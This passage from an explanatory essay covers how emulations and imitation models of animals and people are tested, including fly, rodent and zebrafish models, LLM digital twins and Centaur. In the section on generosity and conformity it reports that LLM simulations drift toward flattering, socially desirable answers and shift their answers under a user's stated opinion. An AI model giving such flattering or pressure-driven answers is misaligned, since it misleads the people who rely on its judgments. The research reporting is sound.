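4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. These change what the fly senses next.

In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used only a few of them and chose by hand how strongly each one affected movement. The model also included visual neurons, but Eon calls their activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced what the simulated fly did.

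Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the body model did the walking and grooming, while the brain model only switched these routines on. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argued that such a body can make almost any signal look like behavior, including the output of a random number generator. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies calls the routines "hard-coded", whereas Eon says they came from imitation learning. The objection applies either way, because the wiring diagram did not produce the movements. Eon largely concedes the point and compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

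Eon acknowledges that its fly largely lacks hunger, fullness, mating state and learning. For studying motives, this is a more serious gap than the ready-made walking, which a model could use and still have a fly's appetite. The link from sugar to feeding does run through the mapped wiring, and the brain model had reproduced it before it had a body. But the simulated fly would presumably start eating whenever it tasted sugar, no matter how much it had just eaten.

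### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Carboncopies made its point about random signals with a diagram. Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe and colleagues went further and built an absurd but working model, a virtual fly controlled by the brain of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. *The digital sphinx*, published in August 2026, describes the model.

The fly's body had 148 sensors, which reported the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. Random connections carried these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so information about a leg joint might reach a neuron that normally detects chemicals. The signals then spread through the worm's wiring. Brunton and colleagues based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses in the real worm. An artificial network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands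 for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. They trained only the decoder, which learned by trial and error to copy the recorded leg movements of real flies, using the MIMIC-MJX software.

The model, which combined a worm's brain with a trained decoder, walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless". They think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's brain, because all the learning happened in the decoder.

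The first version of the paper did not test whether the worm's wiring mattered. One of the three eLife reviewers asked for such a test, suggesting that the wiring be replaced with a random network, a shuffled version of its connections, or some other simple system that changes over time. The other two doubted that the worm's brain was completely irrelevant. Worms wriggle rhythmically and walking is also rhythmic, so the decoder may have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. One of these two reviewers suspected that the same method would be harder to apply to a behavior such as navigating by sight.

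That reviewer also asked how the researchers would have known the model was meaningless if they had not built it that way. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors correctly, the walking would have looked just as good, and the video would not have shown whether the brain mattered.

The requested controls would partly answer the question. Here are three invented sets of results, giving the average error in the leg angles. Each network gets its own decoder, trained from scratch for the same length of time.

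| Network that drives the decoder | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | 5° | 5° | 5° |
| Same connections, shuffled | 5° | 5° | 12° |
| Random network | 5° | 12° | 12° |

In result A, the wiring contributes nothing and the decoder alone produces the behavior. In result B, some property that survives shuffling matters, such as the number of strong connections, but which neuron connects to which does not. The particular wiring matters only in result C. Even then, it might help for the wrong reason, as a worm's rhythm might help a fly to walk. The next step is to compare the activity inside the model with activity in a real brain.

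Correlating the model's activity with that of real neurons can produce a match even if the model has the wrong animal's brain. The simulated worm neurons became more and less active in time with the fly's steps, because signals from the stepping legs were driving them. Many neurons in a real walking fly do the same. The model's activity therefore has to predict the real neurons' activity better than the animal's movements do.

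### Predicting a rat's neurons

The virtual rodent passed this harder test. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) used the forerunner of MIMIC-MJX to train networks to copy the filmed movements of rats. They also recorded from neurons in two of the filmed rats' brain regions involved in movement, the motor cortex and the dorsolateral striatum. They used three rats for each region and recorded for 607 hours in total. A software error had excluded many neurons. *Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) gives the corrected totals as 1,177 neurons in the motor cortex and 2,654 in the striatum, and the findings did not change.

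The researchers had the virtual rat imitate the real rats' movements. They then tried to predict when each real neuron would fire, in steps of 20 milliseconds. Some predictions used measurements of the real rat's movement, such as joint angles, limb speed or forces on the body. Others used the activity inside the virtual rat's network. For most neurons in both regions, the network's activity gave the better prediction, even though the virtual rat's movements differed slightly from the real rat's.

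Aldarondo and colleagues also compared different kinds of networks. The virtual rat's network computes the forces needed to bring the body into a desired position. Two other networks were trained to make predictions instead, one of them about how the body would respond to a command, and neither matched the rats' neural activity as well. Giving the virtual rat a body with the wrong mass, from half to twice the normal value, often made it worse both at copying rats and at predicting their neural activity.

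One result favors Cannell's view that training on behavior recovers some of the computation behind it. The networks that copied the rats most accurately also tended to have the most rat-like internal activity, although nobody had trained them on brain recordings. But physics may allow few other ways to control a rat's body, as with the virtual gallop. Like the MIMIC-MJX rat, the networks are given filmed movements to follow, so the match does not extend to whatever decides where the rat goes. Aldarondo and colleagues also caution that the recorded activity could serve other purposes, such as learning new movements.

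### Silencing neurons in the fly and in the model

Two patterns of activity can match even if they affect behavior differently, so researchers have to interfere with a neuron to find out what it does. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) built this kind of interference into the training of a model of fruit fly courtship in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*.

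A male fly courts a female by chasing her and vibrating a wing to sing. Visual information reaches his central brain through a limited number of neuron types. Researchers genetically silenced 23 of these types, one type per group of males, and recorded how the males courted. Males with silenced LC10a neurons failed to start chases, while males with silenced LC6 or LC26 neurons chased more persistently than usual.

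The model received roughly the last 300 milliseconds of what the male could see and predicted his movements and song. It had 23 units in the middle, one for each silenced neuron type. In what they call knockout training, the researchers set a unit to zero whenever the training data came from a male with the matching type silenced, so the rest of the network had to predict his behavior without that unit.

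To check the model's units, Cowley and colleagues recorded from five of the neuron types in real males watching moving spots and simulated females. The model's training had included no brain recordings. Its units explained about 35% of the variation in the real neurons' responses to the simulated females, after correcting for noise in the recordings. Networks with the same design but no knockout training did significantly worse, and an untrained network did worse still. When the researchers used some of the recordings to find the best mixture of units for each neuron type, the figure rose to about 65%.

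The 35% figure is far from a full match. Some of the gap may be due to the males' state, since a fly held still under a microscope is probably not in the same mood as one chasing a female. The model can't represent that difference because it receives only what the male sees, so it predicts the same pursuit for an eager male and an exhausted one. Knockout training also depends on silencing having a visible effect. In simulations, it correctly identified a neuron type's role if silencing that type changed the behavior.

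Emulation testers could adapt this method by predicting the effect of silencing two neuron types together. They can't leave a single type out of training and predict the effect of silencing it, because that experiment is what matches a model unit to the neuron type. But a model trained on males with LC10a silenced and on males with LC6 silenced can predict how males with both silenced will behave, and its training data includes no such males. Cowley and colleagues also suggest testing combinations.

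### Telling one drive from another

The courtship model copied its behavior from flies. Another approach is to give a model a drive, let it develop its own behavior, and compare both the behavior and the internal activity with an animal's. This comes closer to testing a motive, because researchers can compare how well models with different drives explain the same animal.

*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) checks the mechanism inside a model of a young zebrafish that gives up when swimming has no effect. In the original experiment, another team held a fish's head still and showed it moving stripes, as if a current were carrying it backward. The fish tried to swim, but the stripes did not respond. After a while it stopped trying, and later it tried again. Star-shaped support cells called astrocytes appeared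 to keep a running total of the failed attempts and then suppress swimming.

The virtual fish had a form of curiosity. It carried a fixed memory of how water normally responds to swimming, and it learned a second one about its present surroundings. Let *ε* be the mismatch between what the two memories predict, and *ε̂* its recent average. The reward at each moment was

*r* = |*ε̂* − *ε*|

The virtual fish received the most reward when the mismatch between its two memories had just risen or fallen. The memories matched while it rested and differed when it swam and nothing moved. Switching between swimming and resting kept the reward coming, so the fish learned to alternate as real fish do. Virtual fish with four standard forms of curiosity eventually settled into constant swimming or constant rest.

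Keller and colleagues then matched each recorded brain cell, including about 130,000 neurons and as many astrocytes, to the single most similar unit in the model. The successful model fish accounted for nearly all of the activity that real fish share, and the rival models did much worse. But the researchers had designed the drive with the zebrafish findings in mind, and its running average plays the role that astrocytes were already thought to play. The match supports that explanation of giving up, but it is weaker evidence that modeling could reveal an unknown motive.

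In October 2026, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison, in which a virtual fly was given 20 different drives in turn. Some rewarded surprise, others variety or control over the surroundings. Every 100 milliseconds the fly chose one of seven actions, such as a hard left turn or grooming. The researchers then put it on a virtual ball in darkness, to match an experiment in which activity in one region of real flies' brains weakly predicted whether they would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

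Nine of the 20 drives failed on behavior alone, because each had at least one run with no turns or with turns in only one direction. Another drive, APT, came close to the real flies' average preference for left or right but showed none of their wide variation between individuals. With two drives, the virtual fly's internal activity predicted its turns about as well as a real fly's does, or better, compared with 50% accuracy for guessing.

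| | Turns predicted from internal activity | Turns predicted from recent movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| NGU | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

DIAYN rewards a model for learning several strategies that an observer could tell apart, and NGU rewards it for reaching unfamiliar situations. Kutscher and colleagues favor DIAYN because it has the same ratio as the flies. But NGU is closer to the flies in both of the other columns, and its 66.3% is uncertain by about 9 points either way, enough to allow a ratio of 1.10. Another point in DIAYN's favor is that its nine strategies varied in their preference for left or right much as nine real flies did. But the network receives its current strategy as an input, so some of its foresight may come from being given a strategy that favors one side.

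The internal comparison ruled out several drives that produced predictable turning but lacked the internal signal. Choosing among the remaining drives still required deciding which similarity counts.

### How close is close enough

A model's correlation with brain activity is hard to interpret unless we know how well one real brain predicts another. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) make this comparison the standard in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Their test requires a model to match both an animal's behavior and its internal activity as closely as individual animals normally match each other.

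Let *X*ᵢ be the recorded activity of animal *i*, let *X*ₘ be the model's activity under the same conditions, and let *M* be any measure of the distance between two recordings. The tester collects two sets of distances:

- between animals: *M*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) for every pair of animals
- between model and animals: *M*(*X*ₘ, *X*ᵢ) for every animal

The noise ceiling also applies to brain activity. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

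By this standard, models of some brain regions are much closer to finished than others. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals in parts of the visual system of monkeys and mice, but fall far short in a frontal region of the monkey brain. Keller and colleagues say their zebrafish model passes. Aran Nayebi, one of the four researchers who proposed the test, also supervised the zebrafish and fly exploration projects, so it would be useful for other groups to apply the test.

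As with the lever presses earlier, the first condition is easy to meet in a small experiment, because small experiments often find no significant difference. With three animals per region, as in the virtual rodent experiment, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and the animals. These six distances can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if the model's three distances are the largest, a standard rank test gives a probability of 1 in 20, or 2 in 20 if it allows for differences in either direction. Neither is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so no model could fail the first condition. A bad model would still fail the second, but only if the tester decides in advance how much larger the model's distances may be.

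Feather and colleagues also address the worry that researchers will tune their models to one score. They reply that testers can use many measures and that scores have not simply climbed so far. If every model passes, they say, the experiment was too easy and the field needs richer data. They note that a model may be closer to each animal than the animals are to one another, because it has learned something like an average brain.

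An emulation of mice in general only needs to resemble an average mouse brain. Differing from the target no more than individuals typically differ from each other is too low a standard for an emulation of one person. Suppose the distance between Alice's brain activity and other people's is typically 0.4. An emulation of Alice at a distance of 0.4 would pass, yet it would be no more like her than a stranger is. It should be closer to her than anyone else's brain is, as the 2008 roadmap required, and ideally about as close as her brain activity on Monday is to her brain activity on Friday.

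### Whether matching behavior is enough

The Carboncopies Foundation would set an even stricter standard. It defines an emulation as a system that reproduces all the relevant behaviors of another by recreating its internal dynamics "at some level of detail". For a fly, it would require more than 100,000 model neurons to fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as those in a living fly, including when the fly isn't doing anything in particular. The foundation considers this especially important for uploading people, since their memories and feelings may not show in their behavior.

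Cannell, who helped propose the lo-fi mouse, thinks functional equivalence is enough. He would use the trained virtual mouse as the "gold standard" and train a second network to predict its settings from brain scans. That would be efficient, but any motive missing from the first mouse would also be missing from every later mouse.

Different circuits can produce the same behavior. Voles without the oxytocin receptor, for example, still form bonds. Researchers have a complete wiring diagram of the roughly thirty neurons that produce rhythms in the lobster's stomach, but after decades of work they still can't fully explain how the circuit functions. According to a book quoted in Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), the same neuron can behave very differently in different individuals. If a tester required identical firing from every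 neuron, one healthy lobster might fail as an emulation of another. The comparison between brains in the NeuroAI Turing test avoids this mistake by accepting whatever variation real animals have.

Cannell made his argument in a comment on a post by Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind. Byrnes's post makes a different argument, criticizing plans to copy a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He argues that if the copy behaves wrongly, its builders won't know what they left out, and that even if it seems to behave correctly, they can't tell whether the match is close enough unless they know what each component is supposed to do.

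One of Byrnes's examples matters for tests of motivation that devalue a food by pairing it with illness. An animal that feels sick several hours after eating something new will avoid that food later. In one part of the brain, a new taste starts two chemical processes that take 15 to 30 minutes to begin and wear off after about three hours and eight hours. They seem to keep a record of the taste until any sickness arrives. A model of these neurons that used only the previous few seconds of input would leave this out, and most recordings would not reveal the mistake. A tester who knows what the slow processes are for will also know to try delays of several hours between eating and illness.

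Another of Byrnes's examples partly supports Cannell. When a rat's pups suckle, certain neurons release oxytocin in bursts every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. Researchers knew exactly what these cells did but still needed about twenty years to reproduce the bursts in a model built from the cells' properties. Byrnes points out that writing the bursts directly into a model would have been easy. Copying a function can take far less work than rebuilding its parts, but someone has to know what the function is, and a network fitted to film has no list of functions to copy.

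If functional equivalence means responding as the original would in every possible situation, Cannell is right by definition about outward behavior. But no tester can try every situation, and evidence from inside the model is useful mainly because it bears on the untested ones.

A tester can look for a motive inside a model without matching the model to a real brain neuron by neuron. Take an emulated mouse that presses a lever for food. The tester first finds a pattern of internal activity that changes with the time since the last meal, then holds that pattern at its "just fed" value while the mouse is hungry. If the pattern works as hunger does, the mouse should press less for food, work no harder for it than a fed mouse does, and press for water about as much as before. Changing an unrelated pattern by the same amount should not have these effects. If the mouse keeps pressing for food as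 much as before, the pattern may only track the time since the last meal, and the pressing may depend on something else that coincides with hunger in the recordings, such as darkness.

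## Tests on models that imitate people

The imitation models with the most test results are language models that imitate people rather than mice. They are either given one person's earlier answers or trained on the answers of thousands, and they predict what someone will say or choose next. Researchers have mostly tested their face validity by giving a model and a person the same new question and comparing the answers. Fewer studies test predictive validity by changing the task or how people are treated, then checking whether the model's behavior changes as theirs does. Tests of the dispositions behind the answers are rarer still, and the models do worse on them.

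### Simulations built from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They then took a personality test and played five games for real money, and two weeks later they repeated all of these except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

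According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the original simulations matched people's survey answers 83% as often as the people matched their own earlier answers. Simulations that received only demographic facts, such as age and race, reached 74%. A later revision of the study reran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and also tried adding each person's answers to other survey questions.

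| Test | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey answers | The same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions answered identically | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Correlation with personality scores | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Always choosing the most common survey answer would have matched people's answers 59.3% of the time, so the demographic facts added almost nothing, while the interviews and surveys added a lot. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the model's input, but they estimate that the interviews still contain the answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and give a basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. For example, someone who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. So some of the accuracy comes from reasoning about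 facts, which doesn't require copying the person's motives.

The survey results show face validity on new questions, but nobody changed the participants' situation. Five published experiments came closer to a test of predictive validity, because each compared people who had received different treatments. The simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times as large.

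### The average person and the individual

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions further from the data the models had been given. Its digital twins were language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that read one person's answers to more than 500 questions and then answered new ones as that person. The original people returned for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article, and the twins answered the same questions.

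They calculated accuracy by dividing the average gap between the twin's answers and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so a twin that is off by one point on average scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, just random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
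| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were 75% accurate, only slightly better than the 73% reached by a model with no information about the person. Compared with 14 demographic facts, the 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The answers made more difference to the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. But the correlation was still only 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

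Two kinds of twin can score the same on one of the two measures and differently on the other. In Peng and colleagues' example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

The twins predicted group averages better, typically missing the real ones by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from asking only ten people. An emulation of a population also has to reproduce how much people differ, but the twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

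Peng and colleagues also found that full twins gave answers closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the reverse for simulations that used Claude Opus 5.5, interviews and surveys. Those simulations' answers matched the person's on 73% of survey questions and a generic simulation's on 64%. The newer model or the different questions may explain the difference. Predicting one political opinion from a person's other opinions is easier than predicting how they will react to a newly invented task. Testers should therefore give more weight to new tasks when checking whether an emulation can generalize beyond its training data.

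### Centaur and the shortcut problem

Centaur is a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on text records of 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. Given the instructions and everything a participant has seen and done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

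The usual score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−0.44), or 64%. The table compares these probabilities for Centaur, the original Llama, and models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
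| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar type of task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

The new participants are within the training distribution, because Centaur had trained on other people doing the same experiments. The other rows are progressively further outside it. In the second row, for example, participants looked for rewards by magic carpet, while the training data included only a version with spaceships. These are good results, but the scores do not measure whether a change in the task shifted Centaur's behavior as much as it shifted people's.

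Critics suspected that Centaur was predicting choices without using information about the tasks. Xie and Zhu argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that has learned only this pattern would typically give their actual choice a probability of 61%, even with no information about the task. That is better than the specialist models did with new participants. This would be causal confusion, as with the network that braked whenever the dashboard light was on.

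In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicted best. When they removed everything except the participant's past choices, Centaur still beat the specialist models on two of the four. When they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, it kept predicting ordinary human choices and beat the specialist models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

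The result with only past choices is good evidence of a shortcut, but the result with misleading instructions is weaker evidence. The rest of that prompt still showed a participant who wasn't pressing J every time, so a sensible observer would also have predicted that this person would keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding had removed.

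Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger version of this test. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data, then removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

*R* = (ln *k* − *L*ᵣ) / (ln *k* − *L*₀)

Here *k* is the number of options, *L*₀ is the score with the full prompt and *L*ᵣ is the score with the reduced one. With two options, guessing gives a score of ln 2, or 0.69. If a model scores 0.49 with the full prompt and 0.52 without the instructions, *R* is 0.17/0.20, or 0.85.

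| Prompt | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
| Without the instructions, and with vague phrases such as "a shape" in place of what people saw and what feedback they got | −0.12 |
| Past choices only, with a minimal list of the options | −0.26 |

So on average, past choices alone were not enough, and most of the models' success depended on what participants had seen and been told. But the drop may exaggerate how much the missing content mattered. A model that only lacked information could have scored 0 by giving each option equal probability. Scores below 0 mean the models gave high probability to wrong choices, perhaps because the stripped prompts were unlike anything in their training data. Training new models on the stripped prompts would be a fairer way to measure how well past choices alone predict behavior.

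*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) tested Centaur itself in a new field, predicting how people respond to computer code. It found that Centaur's advantage over Llama came mainly from the task descriptions and the code. In most of the data sets, Llama's predictions depended more than Centaur's on people's general response habits.

Centaur's developers had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. The closest they have come to a reply is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new collection of experiments with about 208,000 participants. Centaur's predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training set. Centaur can't have memorized those tasks, but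 a habit such as repeating the last choice could carry over to them, so the improvement does not fully answer the criticism. Oh and Gobet's smaller models transferred poorly. On the original experiments, all fourteen beat the best model without the special training, but only three did on 18 new experiments.

Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it can recall far too many digits and react at superhuman speed. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, say that simple changes to an experiment make Centaur behave in "wildly implausible" ways. These are failures of predictive validity, because people forget some digits when a list gets longer, and an emulation of a person should too.

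*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. Marcel Binz, who led the project, partly agrees. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, but that he hopes it can be a benchmark for such theories. Oh and Gobet suggest using their own models in a similar way, to estimate the noise ceiling in familiar experiments.

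None of this work shows that a model has captured a particular person. The training data doesn't link participants across experiments, so nobody can check whether the model predicts that someone who is cautious in one task will be cautious in the next. Binz and colleagues' 2026 study also added facts about participants to the prompts, including age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This changed prediction accuracy by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The prompts already included each person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which may be why the added facts made so little difference. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did worse when built on Centaur than when built on GPT-4.1.

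### Generosity, trust and conformity

The games in Park and colleagues' study are the best available test of social dispositions in simulations of particular people. In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to share with someone who has no say. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. In the other two, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, players choose between cooperation and personal gain.

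Two hours of interview did not help the simulations predict people's choices. Simulations built from interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, while predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own inconsistency produced an error of 0.21, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The simulations also leaned toward the choices that earned the most money, and the richer information did not reduce this tendency.

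Training a smaller model on other participants' choices lowered the error to 0.24, but only because it predicted the same answer for almost everyone. Such a model can have a lower error than predicting the average, even without any information about individuals. Suppose three people share half of their money and one shares nothing. Predicting the average share of 0.375 for everyone gives an average error of about 0.19. Predicting half for everyone lowers the error to 0.125, but is still wrong about the one selfish player. A test of an emulation's generosity therefore has to check whether it can tell generous people from selfish ones, as well as how large its errors are.

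Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The language model's training may also contribute. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that turning a language model into a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people, and that reasoning tasks are among the worst affected. The loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the open model Qwen2 to 0.16 in the later Qwen3.5. Most simulations of people use such assistants.

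The digital twins had a different bias on questions about society. They were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care. They also did worse at predicting individuals when one answer would make a person look better than another. This is a serious problem for tests of kindness or honesty, where the flattering answer is usually obvious.

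The evidence on conformity comes from language models that were not imitating anyone in particular. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments on social pressure. A model answered a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. They also told some models to adopt an agreeable personality. This greatly raised the models' agreeableness scores on a personality questionnaire but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how often they changed their answers.

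### Self-description and behavior

Han and colleagues looked for this gap more widely, testing 12 language models on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. In people, questionnaire scores help predict behavior; extraverts, for instance, take more risks. The study checked whether the same was true of the models. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3 235B, one of the larger models, did better, with 82% of its links in the expected direction, so the gap might have closed as models improved.

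In 2026, there was still a gap between how language models described themselves and how they behaved. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and gave both to 25 models. Every model's answers put it in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most models chose the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) examined whether the gap arises because questionnaires written for people ask about traits that language models don't have. It used a questionnaire built around ways in which the models' own behavior differs, and the gap remained for everything except wordiness.

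How a researcher asks may still matter. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares two kinds of questionnaire in 11 leading models, with the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in separate ones. It describes the match between self-report and behavior as "selective". As a human benchmark, it gives a correlation of about 0.47 between people's answers to questionnaires about specific intentions, rather than broad traits, and what they go on to do.

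People's self-reports are therefore far from perfect, and an emulation should reproduce their errors. If a woman calls herself generous but shares 10% of her money in the dictator game, a good emulation of her would call itself generous and share 10%. An emulation that shared half would fit her self-description better but would not behave like her. To test for this, researchers need both self-reports and behavior from the same person, and must keep the behavior out of the training data. They should not accept an emulation's description of its motives as evidence of those motives.

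### Tests that the model may have read about

A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the best-known psychology experiments, so the model may reproduce their results from memory. A network fitted to video of a mouse does not have this problem, because its training data contains no papers about mice.

Peng and colleagues found signs of this with the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. Their digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a newly designed one. A researcher who had used only the classic version would have concluded that the twins shared this human bias.

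Park and colleagues' experiments may have the same problem, because all five came from published work. In one of them, the treatment had no clear effect on the participants, but simulations with only demographic facts showed a significant effect. Either memory of the published result or a stereotyped idea of how people react could explain this. The simulations that included interviews correctly showed no clear effect.

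Han and colleagues argue that contamination is less of a worry for their results, since models that may have read about the questionnaires and the tasks still failed to connect the two. This is reasonable, because prior reading is more likely to help a model pass than to make it fail. Successes need more protection against contamination, so testers can invent a new version of each classic experiment, run it on people first, and keep the materials and results off the internet until they have tested the model. If the emulation matches people on the classic version but not on the new one, the classic result should not count.

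A person's own published words can also contaminate tests of an emulation of them. If a politician has explained in a published interview why she once forgave a rival, a model trained on the interview can repeat her reasons, and the tester will learn little about whether it would forgive anyone else.

### The person's unrecorded state

Each recorded choice came from someone who was tired or rested, calm or upset, but datasets rarely include this information. Centaur's training data include the instructions, what participants saw and what they chose, but not how they had slept. A model without this information has to average over people's states.

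Suppose a man forgives a rude message 90% of the time when he is rested and 30% of the time when he is exhausted, and he is exhausted on half of his evenings. His record shows he forgives 60% of the time. An emulation that forgives 60% of the time, whether rested or exhausted, matches that record. If he then takes a night job that leaves him exhausted every day, his rate falls to 30% while the emulation's stays at 60%.

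An experimenter can withhold food from a mouse for a day and see what changes. Researchers can keep human volunteers awake for a night, but they can't ethically make someone desperate or heartbroken to find out how that person would treat others. An emulation's behavior may matter most in those states.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post on an online AI safety forum, proposes recording the person's brain and body and giving the model this data along with the situation. The model could then just detect a decision the brain has already made, so the post suggests supplying older and older brain data as training goes on. The model would then have to infer how the person's state had changed since the recording. An emulation running on its own would need this ability anyway, because it would have no living brain to supply new data.

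Nobody has shown that this works, and according to the post, the main difficulty is getting such a model to generalize properly. Brain recordings from ordinary days would also contain little information about extraordinary ones. As an easier first step, researchers could log a person's sleep, meals and stress over several months and give them the same kinds of choices throughout. They could then leave the days when the person was most exhausted out of the training data and check whether the emulation predicts what the person did on those days.

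## A test plan for a mouse emulation, worked through

Suppose a laboratory studies how feeding schedules affect mice, and a company offers it an emulation so it can try out schedules before any living animal goes hungry. The laboratory's director must decide whether the emulation preserves two dispositions of real mice, their appetite for food and their attachment to a cagemate. The mouse and emulation results in this plan are invented, but the plan also uses one set of published rat data.

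### The purpose and the two dispositions

The director wants to know how adult female mice of one strain, living in pairs, respond to changes in feeding and housing, so the original being emulated is a population of mice. She needs much less from the emulation than someone who wants to replace a person's whole brain. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) argues that such a replacement would have to preserve the person's sense of self.

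She describes each disposition as a set of changes in behavior. Mice with an appetite for food should seek it more after missing meals and less after it has made them ill. Mice attached to a cagemate should seek the cagemate more after time apart and stay with her longer than with a stranger. Time away from the cagemate should have little effect on how much they seek food, and missed meals should have little effect on how much they seek the cagemate.

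Each disposition gets two measures. The first uses an arena with a nest in the middle, food at one end, and a companion behind a wire screen at the other. Cameras record how many seconds per minute a mouse spends at each end. The first ten minutes don't count, because a mouse may sniff any newcomer out of curiosity. On other days, the mouse can press one lever for pellets and another to open a door to the companion, with the usual position swaps and empty-room controls. If mice in a pilot test stay no longer with a cagemate than with a stranger, they have no attachment for an emulation to preserve, and the director should drop that half of the claim. The rest of this example assumes that they do stay longer.

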